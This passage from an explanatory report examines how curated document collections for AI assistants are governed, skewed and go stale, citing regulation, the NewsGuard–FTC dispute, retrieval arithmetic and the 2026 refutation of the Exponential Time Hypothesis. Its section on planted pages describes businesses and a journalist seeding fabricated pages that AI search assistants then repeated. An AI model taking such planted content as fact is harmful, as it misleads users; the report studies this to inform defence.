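Suppose one expert gives a document 4 points and another gives it 2. Software hides the 4 in the line $y = 4 + 3x$ and sends 7, 10 and 13, the values at $x = 1, 2, 3$, to three separate computers, one value to each. It hides the 2 in $y = 2 + 5x$ and sends them 7, 12 and 17. The first computer receives a 7 from each expert, so its numbers don't show who gave the higher score. Each computer adds its two numbers, which gives 14, 22 and 30. Any two of these sums determine the line $y = 6 + 8x$, and its value at $x = 0$ is the total score, 6. Real systems use random lines or curves and a form of arithmetic in which a single value reveals nothing about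 the score.

A separate proof shows that each score came from an authorised expert and was within the permitted range. The totals then affect how documents rank, and users can recalculate the ranking to check it.

Secret votes protect experts from pressure, but no expert has to justify a score. A patients' group could verify that its preferred guideline received 6 points out of 20 and never find out why. That fails Daniels and Sabin's publicity condition, however good the cryptography is. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a score shows the committee's approval rather than truth, and they assume that enough participants are honest. Someone also has to choose the experts, so the curator's power remains but moves to an earlier stage.

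### What laws and contracts require

In the European Union, companies that provide general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. The summary must name the websites that supplied the most scraped text, normally the top 10 percent of domains scraped. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, regulators gained the power on 2 August 2026 to fine companies that don't comply, and the maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

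The mandatory summary doesn't cover documents that a system retrieves while answering, unless the model also learns from them. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains that the relevant article of the AI Act mentions only training. In a footnote, the Commission accepts that the influence of retrieved data on a model's outputs "may be significant" and says that companies may disclose it voluntarily. A company may therefore not have to name a website that its assistant cites a thousand times a day if the model wasn't trained on it.

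American rules on medical software come closer to covering retrieved sources. Software that supports doctors' decisions can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the American regulator of medicines and medical devices, recommends identifying the underlying sources, for example by giving a clinical guideline's date or version. Developers may use another approach if it lets doctors do the same review. The guidance also suggests that the information behind a recommendation should not omit anything material, which is relevant to how developers choose sources as well as how they cite them. But a doctor who reviews the cited guideline cannot easily discover a better one that the developer left out.

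Software that gives recommendations to patients doesn't qualify for this exemption, and the FDA treats it as a device. An American version of the fatigue assistant could therefore fall under device rules, although the agency has separate, lighter policies for some low-risk products. In either case, the guidance doesn't give a patients' group a procedure for challenging a source.

Another part of the American government wants to require less disclosure. Developers of certified health record software currently have to provide detailed information about any predictive AI tools they supply with it, according to the law firm Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the health department's technology office, ASTP/ONC, proposes removing these "model card" requirements entirely. The office argues that cutting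 certification rules would reduce costs for developers and healthcare providers.

German regulators have written guidance specifically about RAG, but it focuses on data protection. In October 2025, the country's data protection authorities published 18 pages of legal and technical advice for companies and public bodies, as DSK's *Datenschutzkonferenz veröffentlicht Orientierungshilfe zu KI-Systemen mit Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) announced. Bavaria's data protection commissioner has also published questions for public bodies that buy or use such systems, in BayLfD's *AI in a nutshell 1*. Such advice can help a hospital protect patients' records, but a corpus could comply with data protection law and still contain only one side of a medical dispute.

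Procurement contracts can fill some of these gaps. Einarsson and colleagues advise public bodies to ask suppliers where a system's answers come from and who checks the sources, as well as how accurate the answers are. A buyer could go further and require a public source list, a deadline for objections and an outside appeal, with a financial penalty for ignoring the appeal's result. The health service in the invented case did this, and its patients benefited without having to negotiate. A small clinic has much less bargaining power, and someone using a free app has almost none. Strict terms can also deter some suppliers from bidding, which may leave the buyer dependent on a large company that is hard to replace.

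## How a collection comes to favour one viewpoint, and what prevents it

Viewpoint capture occurs when a corpus comes to favour one side of a dispute for reasons other than the quality of the evidence. This can happen without anyone intending it, for example because the curators share an outlook, one side complains more than the other, or a publisher refuses to sell. An appeals panel judges one document at a time, so it can decide every case correctly and still leave a corpus that favours one side.

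### Telling capture from a fair exclusion

A corpus can be lopsided without the curator being biased. The curator may have left out one side's documents because their methods were poor, or nearly all the good evidence may support the other side. Someone may also have made a mistake. If the software can't read scanned pages and one ministry publishes only scans, that ministry's case will be missing even though nobody objected to it. The answers will still favour one side, but a fair curator would fix the problem on hearing of it. The problem becomes capture if the curator fixes such mistakes only when they hurt a favoured side.

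By one test, an exclusion is capture if the curator would have admitted the document had it argued the opposite case with equally good evidence. Outsiders can't know what the curator would have done, but they can look for a pattern in the exclusions. Suppose a curator rejects 12 of the 20 small studies on one side and 2 of the 20 on the other, each time giving "too few participants" as the reason. If the studies are about equally small, their size probably wasn't the real reason.

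The test works well on vaccine safety. Studies of hundreds of thousands of children have found no link between the measles vaccine and autism. A curator who leaves out a weak paper claiming such a link would presumably also leave out an equally weak paper claiming that the vaccine prevents autism, so the exclusion is justified. But the vaccine is known to occasionally cause seizures brought on by fever. A curator who hides that fact to avoid frightening parents has captured the corpus, even if the aim is to protect children.

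Economists still disagree about how many jobs a higher minimum wage eliminates, partly because they disagree about which places to compare. If 60 of the 100 sound studies find little or no job loss, a collection with the same 60 to 40 split doesn't unfairly favour one viewpoint. It would if a labour ministry accepted a method of comparison in studies that found no job losses but rejected the same method in studies that found some.

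Kashmir is a harder case because no document can prove who ought to control it, although a curator can check which parts India, Pakistan and China each control now. India also has a far larger English-language press than Pakistan, so a corpus that mirrored what exists in English would mostly contain Indian accounts, and the number of articles isn't evidence of who is right. Since evidence can't settle the question, the curator has to choose the mix of sources on some other basis, and the definition would count every possible mix as capture.

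Under Daniels and Sabin's relevance condition, a curator could include each government's own statement of its claim alongside independent histories, because supporters of either country could accept the reason for that choice as relevant. The curator would also need to include the views of Kashmiris who want independence, which a simple balance between the two governments would leave out.

### Curators who agree and objectors who organise

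Curators who think alike can drive out the people who would have corrected them. According to an evaluation that the Wikimedia Foundation published in 2021, a group of like-minded administrators controlled the Croatian Wikipedia for about a decade and blocked editors who objected to its nationalist account of history. On the English Wikipedia, by contrast, the departure of editors who favoured fringe views brought the article on homeopathy closer to the science.

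One curator's judgements can also end up in someone else's system. Einarsson and colleagues took their list of preferred sites from esbvaktin.is, the doctoral student's fact-checking project, which had classified those sites as "high confidence". They recognised the risk of letting one project influence their own. Nothing suggests that the student favoured either camp, but the list used in a public service still omitted Iceland's public broadcaster.

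Organised objectors can bias a collection from outside, as the campaigns against thousands of American library titles did. This can happen even if every complaint is correct. Suppose a corpus has 100 documents on each side of a dispute, and ten on each side contain a serious error. Campaigners for side A check all of side B's documents and report the ten bad ones. Side B has fewer volunteers, who check 20 of side A's documents and find two with serious errors.

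A fair panel upholds all 12 complaints. Side A, which is better organised, now has 98 documents and side B has 90, but all eight remaining errors are in side A's documents. To prevent this, a curator who upholds a complaint could check a sample of similar documents from the other side.

### China's rules on sources

China's government restricts which sources AI companies may use. Its 2023 measures require public generative AI services to respect the "core values of socialism" and to train on data from legitimate sources, according to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*. Under a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, a company must check a random sample of a source, which may be an entire website, before collecting data from it (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity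 Technology* (2025)). If more than 5 percent of the content contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the company may not collect from that source. After collecting data from sources that pass, it must check that data in the same way.

The standard lists 29 kinds of illegal and unhealthy information. Many of them, such as defamation and the promotion of terrorism, would worry regulators almost anywhere. Others are political, including "harming the national image" and undermining national unity. An inspector who thought that six of 100 sampled articles harmed the national image could rule out a foreign newspaper, even if all 100 were accurate. The company would lose the newspaper's science reporting too, because the threshold applies to the whole source.

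A company can't avoid the difficulty by making its model refuse political questions. The standard's suggested tests include at least 500 questions that a model should answer, on subjects such as China's system, history and "heroic martyrs". Companies must also bring answers closer to "mainstream perception", which may be hard to distinguish from the official view on political questions.

*Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes an earlier version of the standards as mainly an attempt to stop AI systems producing content the Communist Party finds objectionable, including pornography, hate speech and criticism of the party's monopoly on power. In its introduction to the final version, CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

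The standard's source rules apply to training data, not to documents a system retrieves. The *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission, cover retrieval by public bodies. They recommend RAG for answering the public's questions. Under the guidelines, departments should build "trustworthy knowledge bases" from authoritative, accurate and current sources and record where the data came from. For this kind of work they should use only models that companies have filed with the internet regulator, and county governments should generally use the same models as the level above them.

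Much of this is ordinary, since GOV.UK Chat also answers only from official pages and sharing one system saves money. But a British user who distrusts GOV.UK Chat can read newspapers that attack the government, whereas in China the government also controls the press. A slant in one province's shared model could also reach every county that uses it.

### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

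In the United States, the main dispute is about NewsGuard, a private company that rates news sources. A curator who builds an allow-list from its scores adopts any bias in them, including any that officials introduce.

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. He has accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts against conservative media and said it seems to give major left-leaning outlets "a free pass". In May 2025 the FTC demanded records covering most of the company's work since 2018, and NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*.

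That September, the FTC set a condition for the merger of two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic. Advertising agencies use ratings like NewsGuard's to keep their clients' ads off unsuitable websites. Under the condition, the merged company can't direct advertising based on "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" or "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless an advertiser explicitly asks for it.

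NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, filed in February 2026, accuses the FTC of punishing the company for its opinions at the urging of Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster that NewsGuard rates poorly. The company points out that it scores Fox News above MSNBC and the *Daily Caller* above the *Daily Kos*. It adds that two advocacy groups accused it of opposite biases within a few months.

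These defences are weaker than they look, because NewsGuard picked the pairs itself, and criticism from both sides doesn't show that the ratings are fair on average. A better defence is that NewsGuard publishes its criteria and the evidence for each score, and lets outlets respond before publication, so a publisher can dispute a particular finding.

The FTC presents its actions as protecting competition. In March 2026 it rejected NewsGuard's argument that the demand for records was retaliation for protected speech. In April it settled with three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, on terms much like Omnicom's, and described this as stopping collusion between the largest agencies (FTC, 2026). If rival agencies did agree to withhold advertising money from certain outlets, a competition regulator had good reason to step in. But the terms also stop an agency from using an accurate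 rating by default, even if it has made no agreement with its rivals.

The FTC dropped its demand for records the day after announcing the settlement, saying it no longer needed them. A federal judge then refused to temporarily block the Omnicom condition because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, and did not decide the free speech question. NewsGuard argued its appeal on 6 October 2026 (MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition*, 2026). The judges questioned its lawyer about what harm the FTC had caused (Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). They had apparently not ruled by early December.

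A year earlier, the same court had refused to suspend an order protecting Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, from a similar demand for records (*Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, D.C. Circuit, 2025).

None of this orders an AI company to add or drop a source. The risk to a curator is indirect, because a rating company that loses customers may rate fewer sites or go easier on outlets with powerful friends. In July 2026 the FTC also consulted on a policy statement about the accuracy of AI answers. *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (Masnick, 2026) argues that the statement would let the agency punish companies for answers it dislikes. Masnick is a fierce critic of Ferguson, and the proposal may never lead to a case. But if the FTC did use the statement that way, the pressure would fall on the answers themselves.

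### Licences

OpenEvidence licenses part of its corpus from publishers such as Wiley. These deals depend on the price and on whether the publisher wants to sell, not on the evidence in any given article. They make the collection favour one viewpoint only if the publishers who sign hold different views from those who don't. In medicine the difference is probably small, since a large publisher's journals carry trials with both favourable and unfavourable results.

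A news assistant is more at risk of favouring one viewpoint. Suppose three newspapers that oppose a wealth tax sign contracts with the operator, while two that support it are suing the operator for copying their articles. The operator has taken no position on the tax, but its corpus now contains only one side. Respecting a refusal has the same effect. China's standard, for example, forbids companies from collecting pages whose owners have opted out of automated collection. That is fair to the owners, but it lets them influence what the model learns.

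It is unclear how much licences have skewed any system's answers. A curator could make the problem visible by listing the documents it wanted but couldn't license, and the assistant could at least link to them.

### Planted pages and gaps in coverage

People also publish web pages to influence the answers of AI systems that search the open web. In March 2026 a Chinese television exposé revealed a trade in such pages. Businesses had mass-produced promotional articles with made-up reviews and invented experts, and published them where language models were likely to pick them up, according to 上观新闻's *“让AI提到你”成了一门新生意，AI信源治理成新课题* (2026). Einarsson and colleagues cite a journalist who put a fabricated claim on a personal page and found mainstream AI assistants repeating it as fact within a day.

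China now has voluntary standards for this business, including rules on manipulation (Pentzek, *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*, 2026). In October the AI company DeepSeek announced that its search service filters out manipulated pages. The commentator 寻空, in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* (2026), replies that announcing a filter doesn't mean it can catch everything. Even so, 寻空 doubts that the part of the trade that profits from AI systems' poor judgement can last as those systems get better at checking.

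Planted pages have the most influence on AI answers when few reliable pages cover the same subject. The journalist had invented the claim, so the assistants were unlikely to find a reliable page that contradicted it. Research on Russian propaganda has moved towards the same explanation. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Kremlin network of websites about a third of the time. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues found in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that only 5 percent of the answers they tested repeated such claims. They concluded that chatbots mostly cited the network where reliable sources had written little. The two tests used different questions, which may explain part of the gap between the figures.

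If gaps are the main problem, deleting planted pages won't be enough, because somebody can publish more. The curator also needs a good article on the subject. A closed corpus keeps planted pages out, but it has the same kind of gaps, and unanswered questions show where they are. Evrópuvefur's editors could use their site's unanswered questions to decide which articles to commission.

### How a balanced corpus can still leave a view out

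Suppose 20 percent of the relevant passages in a corpus support a minority view, and that this is a fair share given the evidence. The software sends five passages to the model. If it drew them at random from a large corpus, each would have a 0.8 chance of not supporting the minority view, and the chance of all five leaving it out would be

$$0.8^5 = 0.328$$

The model would write about a third of its answers without seeing the minority view at all. The chance falls as the number of passages rises:

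| Passages sent to the model | Chance of missing a view held in 20% of passages | Chance of missing a view held in 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 86% |
| 5 | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% |
| 20 | 1% | 36% |

The first chance falls below 5 percent at 14 passages. Sending more passages costs more and, as Hossain and colleagues point out, brings in more claims that contradict each other.

Real systems rank passages by how similar they are to the question rather than drawing them at random, so the same question usually brings back much the same five passages. For that question, the minority view is nearly always present or nearly always absent. A lot depends on the words the user chooses. Pakistan calls the part of Kashmir it controls Azad Kashmir, and India calls it Pakistan-occupied Kashmir. A user who types one of these names will tend to get passages by people who use it, and may never see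 the other side.

Ranking can also give a minority of documents too much space in the answers. Campaigners often write directly about the disputed question, while the evidence against them may be in long reports on a broader subject. A curator therefore can't judge how balanced the answers are by counting documents. The one-sided documents that Yang, Dong and colleagues added had a strong effect even though they always made up less than a fifth of a topic's collection.

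### Choosing people and documents

The same arithmetic applies to the people who choose. If a fifth of the available experts hold a minority view and an operator picks seven at random, the panel will have no such member 21 percent of the time. An operator who wants a mixed panel therefore has to select for it. The evidence that mixed panels work is indirect. When Pennycook and Rand combined ratings from both sides of American politics, the results matched experts' ratings mainly on fake news sites. A politically mixed panel can still share a blind spot, for example if all seven members are professors.

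An operator could admit a document only if people who usually disagree with each other approve of it, as X does with Community Notes. Suppose 90 percent of one group and 20 percent of an equally large group approve of a document. A simple majority rule would admit it, because its overall support is 55 percent, but a rule requiring approval from half of each group would not. A document approved by 65 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other would pass under either rule.

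Such a rule makes it hard for one side to take over, but it also gives each side a veto. A group that rejected vaccines could keep out the best vaccine trials, and on Kashmir the rule might leave only documents too bland to explain the conflict. The evidence from X concerns corrections to single posts, so it is of little use for judging how the rule would work on whole collections. The rule seems better suited to confirming that a document contains an error than to deciding what a corpus should include.

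The curator can avoid the veto by keeping a separate collection for each main position and having the software take some passages from each. As long as each collection has something relevant, no position goes missing, and the 33 percent falls to zero. The fixed mix of passages that Yang, Dong and colleagues tested worked in a similar way and removed much of the slant. But someone has to decide what the positions are, and a dispute with five positions would use up every place. If users can switch collections off, many will probably keep only the one they agree with.

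### Searching for disagreement and checking the answers

Software can also look for variety within a single corpus. Einarsson and colleagues used a method called maximal marginal relevance to pick varied passages when they were preparing their test questions. It chooses passages one at a time by a score such as

$$\text{score}(d) = \lambda \cdot \text{rel}(d) - (1 - \lambda) \cdot \text{sim}(d, S)$$

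Here $\text{rel}(d)$ is the relevance of passage $d$, $\text{sim}(d, S)$ is its similarity to the closest passage already chosen, and $\lambda$ sets how much each counts. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a near-copy of a chosen passage scores −0.035 if its relevance is 0.88 and its similarity is 0.95. A less relevant passage on another aspect of the subject, with relevance 0.80 and similarity 0.50, scores 0.15, so the system chooses it instead.

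This method stops five copies of one press release from filling all five places. It is much worse at finding disagreement, because a passage can differ from the others without contradicting them. Also, "the rise led to job losses" and "the rise led to no job losses" use nearly the same words and may get nearly the same vector, so the method could discard one as a copy of the other.

EVIDENTIALRAG avoids that mistake by using a small language model to extract the claim from each passage. It merges different wordings of the same claim, so that "NYC" and "New York City" don't count as a conflict. Hossain and colleagues report that about 35 percent of its answers to ambiguous questions were unsupported, compared with 45 percent for an established method.

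However, the system takes its list of possible answers from the passages it has retrieved. If all five passages support the majority view and each leaves 0.2 of its weight uncommitted, the uncommitted share falls to $0.2^5$, or about 0.0003, and the system answers with near certainty. So when the search misses the minority view, the system can't detect the disagreement.

An operator can catch some of those cases by checking whole answers. It could ask the assistant 200 contested questions, score each answer's leaning from +1 to −1 and average the scores, as Yang, Dong and colleagues did. With 200 answers, chance could easily move the average by about 0.1, so only a larger lean would be meaningful. The operator should also ask each question twice, once in each side's vocabulary.

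It is hard to know what the average score should be. Zero may be right for the minimum wage, but it would be alarming for the claim that vaccines cause autism. Comparing scores before and after a change to the corpus avoids part of this problem, because a sudden shift needs explaining even if the right score is unknown.

If a curator publishes its exclusions and its reasons for them, a critic can count how often it applied each reason to each side, as with the small studies. Publication also makes it easier to tell a specific complaint from a general accusation of bias. It doesn't protect a curator from political attack, and the FTC targeted NewsGuard even though NewsGuard had disclosed its criteria.

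### False balance

Most of these remedies give some views more space than they would otherwise get, and those views are sometimes wrong. A reader who sees two passages linking vaccines to autism and two denying the link may conclude that scientists are evenly divided. Journalists call this false balance. Fixed mixes and separate corpora are the remedies most likely to cause it.

The usual reply is that balance should follow the evidence. When good studies have settled a question of fact, the corpus should reflect the answer. It should give competing views equal space only on questions that evidence or shared values leave open. This seems right, but the corpus should still mention rejected views. A parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism needs a passage that explains the claim and why researchers rejected it. Without one, the assistant may guess or decline to answer, and the parent may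 turn to a less reliable source.

Critics can answer that the curator still decides which questions are settled, so a captured curator could call its opponents' view refuted. No rule about proportions prevents this. But a curator can publish its judgement that a question is settled, explain the grounds, and let people appeal against it as they would against the removal of a document.

Curators will sometimes get that judgement wrong in good faith. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, and few believed Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who suspected a bacterium. A medical corpus that left out their work in 1983 would have matched expert opinion, yet that work won them a Nobel Prize in 2005.

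## How a vetted collection goes out of date, and how to keep it current

A document is stale when events or later findings have superseded it but it remains in the corpus. A medical corpus from 1983 without Marshall and Warren's work on ulcers would have become less accurate over the next two decades, even if nobody changed a word of it. Strict curators run a greater risk of staleness than lax ones because careful checking takes time.

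### Four kinds of staleness

| What happened | Example | How the curator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| The world changed | A page names a chancellor who has left office | Follow the news, or recheck on a set date |
| Researchers overturned a finding | A textbook blames ulcers on stress and acid | Read new research |
| An authority replaced or withdrew the document | An amendment bans the summer bonfires that older rules allowed | Watch for the publisher's announcement |
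| The document is sound but lacks later work | A review covers ten trials, and an eleventh has since appeared | Repeat the review's search |

An outdated source is easiest to catch automatically when it has been formally replaced, because somebody usually announces the replacement. It is hardest to notice when it only lacks newer evidence. A review that omits the newest trial may contain no false sentences, so checking its facts wouldn't show that it is out of date.

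Whether a document is stale also depends on the question. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) gives the example of a court deciding whether a doctor was negligent. The court needs to know what medical knowledge was available at the time of treatment. If the corpus held only the newest guidelines, the court would judge the doctor by findings made after the treatment. So a curator can't solve the problem just by deleting old documents.

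### Why stricter vetting means older knowledge

Suppose researchers take three months to write up a result, a journal takes nine months to review and publish it, and the curator's panel meets every six months. The result reaches the corpus 12 to 18 months after the discovery. Until then, the assistant keeps citing the work that the result contradicts. The delay is longer if the curator also waits for a second team to confirm the result.

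Each of these checks keeps out some errors, so the delay may be worth it. But a curator who counts only the bad documents that vetting excluded will overestimate its benefit, because that count omits the good documents that vetting delayed.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, a hypothesis that computer scientists had relied on for 27 years turned out to be false. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has $n$ yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions. Each condition names three variables, or their opposites, and requires at least one of the three to be true. The puzzle asks whether any combination of answers meets every condition. Trying all the combinations takes about $2^n$ steps.

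In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ above zero. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm, found by its AI, that takes

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, apart from a much smaller factor. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction $\log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$ is 1 when $n$ is $2^{16}$, one half when $n$ is $2^{256}$ and one sixteenth when $n$ is $2^{65536}$. It eventually falls below any fixed $c$, so the hypothesis is false. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the hypothesis "is toast".

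The sizes in that calculation are far beyond any real puzzle. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out that the algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses (conditions), more than any computer's memory could hold. An outdated corpus would still give sound practical advice to a programmer who asked whether to expect a fast general method for 3-SAT, but it would give a wrong answer to a researcher who asked whether the hypothesis holds.

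### Which documents became false and which lost support

Hundreds of papers or more used ETH to argue that other problems are hard. The refutation affects their statements in different ways:

| Statement in a document | Status since 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|
| 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps | False |
| If ETH is true, Independent Set needs exponential time | Still a correct theorem, but its condition is false |
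| Independent Set needs exponential time | False |
| No algorithm for $k \times k$ Clique needs far fewer than $k^k$ steps | Lost its support, but may be true |
| The fastest known way to count independent sets takes about $1.233^n$ steps | Out of date |
| The best algorithms for Subset Sum take roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps | Unaffected |

Independent Set asks for a large group of points in a network with no two linked. Whether a claim of this sort became false depends on how many variables it takes to translate the problem into 3-SAT. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that Independent Set needs few enough for the new algorithm to speed it up too. But if the chosen points must form one connected network, a natural translation uses about $n \log n$ variables. The new algorithm's exponent is then roughly $n\sqrt{\log n}\,\log\log n$, which is worse than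 the exponent of $n$ for trying every set of points.

In $k \times k$ Clique, the task is to choose one person from each of $k$ teams of $k$ people so that everyone chosen knows everyone else. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, notes that nobody has shown how to use the new algorithms to solve this problem much faster in general. Szeider has proposed keeping the old limit as a separate hypothesis.

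The entry on counting independent sets is sound, but later work has overtaken it. *Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (2026) improves the record from $1.2330^n$ to $1.2287^n$, but lists this improvement among the results that the refutation supersedes.

A curator who deleted every paper that mentions the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) would lose a lot of good work. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the old arguments still work from a weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, though their conclusions become slightly weaker. For 3-SAT puzzles that can be drawn flat without crossing lines, ETH ruled out any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$. The Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out an exponent of $n^{0.49}$, or any other fixed power below one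 half, but not $\sqrt{n}/\log n$. The paper contrasts how much survives with a *WIRED* headline that called decades of research "irrelevant".

Other assumptions fell at about the same time. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, reports in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that Anthropic found an algorithm taking about $n^{1.9992}$ steps to check whether any three of $n$ numbers add up to zero. Researchers had widely believed that the exponent could not go below 2. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refutes another assumption and says that the limits built on it "have now lost their basis". Many of those problems are open again, though this doesn't mean they have fast solutions.

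### What a corpus of peer-reviewed work would have missed

News of the refutation spread through preprints, notes and blogs. OpenAI's paper came with a proof that a computer had checked in Lean, a language for formal proofs. The next day, Anthropic posted its own refutation, and the researcher Pasin Manurangsi updated a paper to replace ETH with a weaker hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues' replacement results followed in November. A corpus limited to peer-reviewed articles would probably have none of this in early December, since journals and conferences usually take months to review a paper.

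A vetted collection could well include a new reference book on the limits of algorithms, by Erik Demaine, William Gasarch and Mohammad Hajiaghayi. The book is more than 500 pages long, and MIT Press published it just before three of its chapters became obsolete, as Gasarch acknowledges in a November 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity. An assistant that relied on the book could still tell a student that experts widely believe the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), and it would be citing the book accurately.

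The experts had been reasonable. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow admitted that nobody could be completely confident in complexity assumptions but thought researchers were unlikely to disprove them soon. His prediction held for ten years. A reliable source can still go out of date, because even a careful author can't cite a result that doesn't exist yet.

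A rule that admits only journal articles also substitutes the place of publication for the evidence. For a mathematical claim, a computer-checked proof is usually stronger evidence than two referees' approval, provided someone confirms that the formal statement matches the intended claim. Szeider made this check for OpenAI's proof the day after the announcement and found that the statement was correct, though for a slightly weaker bound.

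### What outdated passages do to answers

*HoH* (2025) tested models with current passages, outdated passages, both or neither. Models did worse with outdated passages alone than with no relevant information, and adding outdated passages to current ones also lowered accuracy. The best model, Llama-70B, scored only 51.7 percent overall.

A newer model handled outdated passages better when it also had the right one. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8 percent of questions correctly from good passages alone and 64.6 percent when outdated ones were added. Passages designed to mislead reduced its score to 43.1 or 34.0 percent, depending on the type of passage. Filtering the passages first raised those two scores to 57.6 and 43.1 percent, but it didn't help with outdated passages, where accuracy was 62.5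 percent. That may be because an outdated page was once correct and has none of the usual signs of a bad source.

Retrieval can still improve on the model's memory. *Legal-R1* (2026) tested its model on the text of Chinese laws. Without retrieval, the model produced an old version of an article on consumer rights that lacked a clause protecting personal information. With retrieval, it gave the current text, and its scores rose on 364 of 500 questions.

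### Finding a relevant rule that is not the one in force

Laws cause a particular problem for search because successive versions look almost the same. Article 219 of the French tax code set the standard company tax rate at 33⅓ percent in 2018, 31 percent in 2019 and 25 percent from 2022. The article kept its number and little besides the rate changed, so the versions have nearly identical vectors.

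Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, put 209 questions about past or future French tax law to 11 models. An answer counted only if it gave both the right article and the right figure for the date:

| What the model could use | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Its own memory | 3.0% |
| The current version of each article | 2.7% |
| All versions, with the date used in the search | 98.3% |

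The two low figures don't apply to ordinary tax questions, because the researchers kept only questions that every model had failed from memory, and the current text contained the answer to only one of them. The high figure is more informative, though most questions named the article, which made the search easier. It suggests models can apply old law well once the software gives them the right version.

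*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) supports this with questions about statutes. Its system worked out the relevant date from the question, then excluded every version of a statute not valid on that date. Accuracy dropped substantially without this filter. However, the relevant date can be hard to work out. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that the law in force at the time of the events usually governs a dispute, but a newer law sometimes applies if it fills a gap or protects people's rights better.

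The document that matters sometimes barely resembles the question. A page about a drug's dose will match a question about the dose better than the notice that withdrew the drug. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) therefore treats finding the document that governs a subject as a separate task from finding the most similar one. Checking an answer against its sources wouldn't reveal that a source was out of date, because, as *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) points out, an answer can be "perfectly faithful" to an old provision and completely wrong about the law on the date in question.

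### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers that contain serious errors or fraud, but the papers remain in circulation. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched for 38,422 retracted papers in a collection used to train language models and estimated that it contained about 12,200 of them. For 79 percent of a sample of 145 papers, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. These figures describe training data, but a curator who bulk-loads old articles into a corpus could easily reproduce the problem.

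Models are poor at recognizing retracted articles. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models without web access on the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. The models labeled 82, 84 and 88 percent of them as not retracted. They very rarely labeled sound articles as retracted, with 55 false alarms among 34,070 sound articles when given the full text.

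### How fast an untouched collection decays

In 2007 Kaveh Shojania and colleagues studied 100 medical reviews and estimated that half of them needed updating within 5.5 years. If a whole corpus aged at that constant rate, the share still current after $t$ years would be

$$C(t) = 0.5^{t/5.5}$$

No one has updated the Icelandic corpus for 13 years. After that long, about 19 percent of documents ($0.5^{2.36}$) would still be current. By the same formula, later work would overtake about 12 percent of current documents in a year, so if a curator learns of everything a year late, roughly 12 percent of the collection would always be outdated.

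These figures are only an illustration, because Shojania and colleagues studied medical reviews, and an article on the founding of the European Union goes out of date much more slowly than one on a new drug. A review that needs updating may also still be right. In the Icelandic test, reviewers flagged an outdated source in only 6 percent of the answers from the corpus, far fewer than we would expect from the formula, although the reviewers may have missed some.

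The formula also assumes that documents go out of date one by one. ETH undermined a large number of papers in a single day, and an election can do the same to a government's pages. A corpus that is almost entirely current can therefore be badly out of date a day later.

### Weeding and expiry dates

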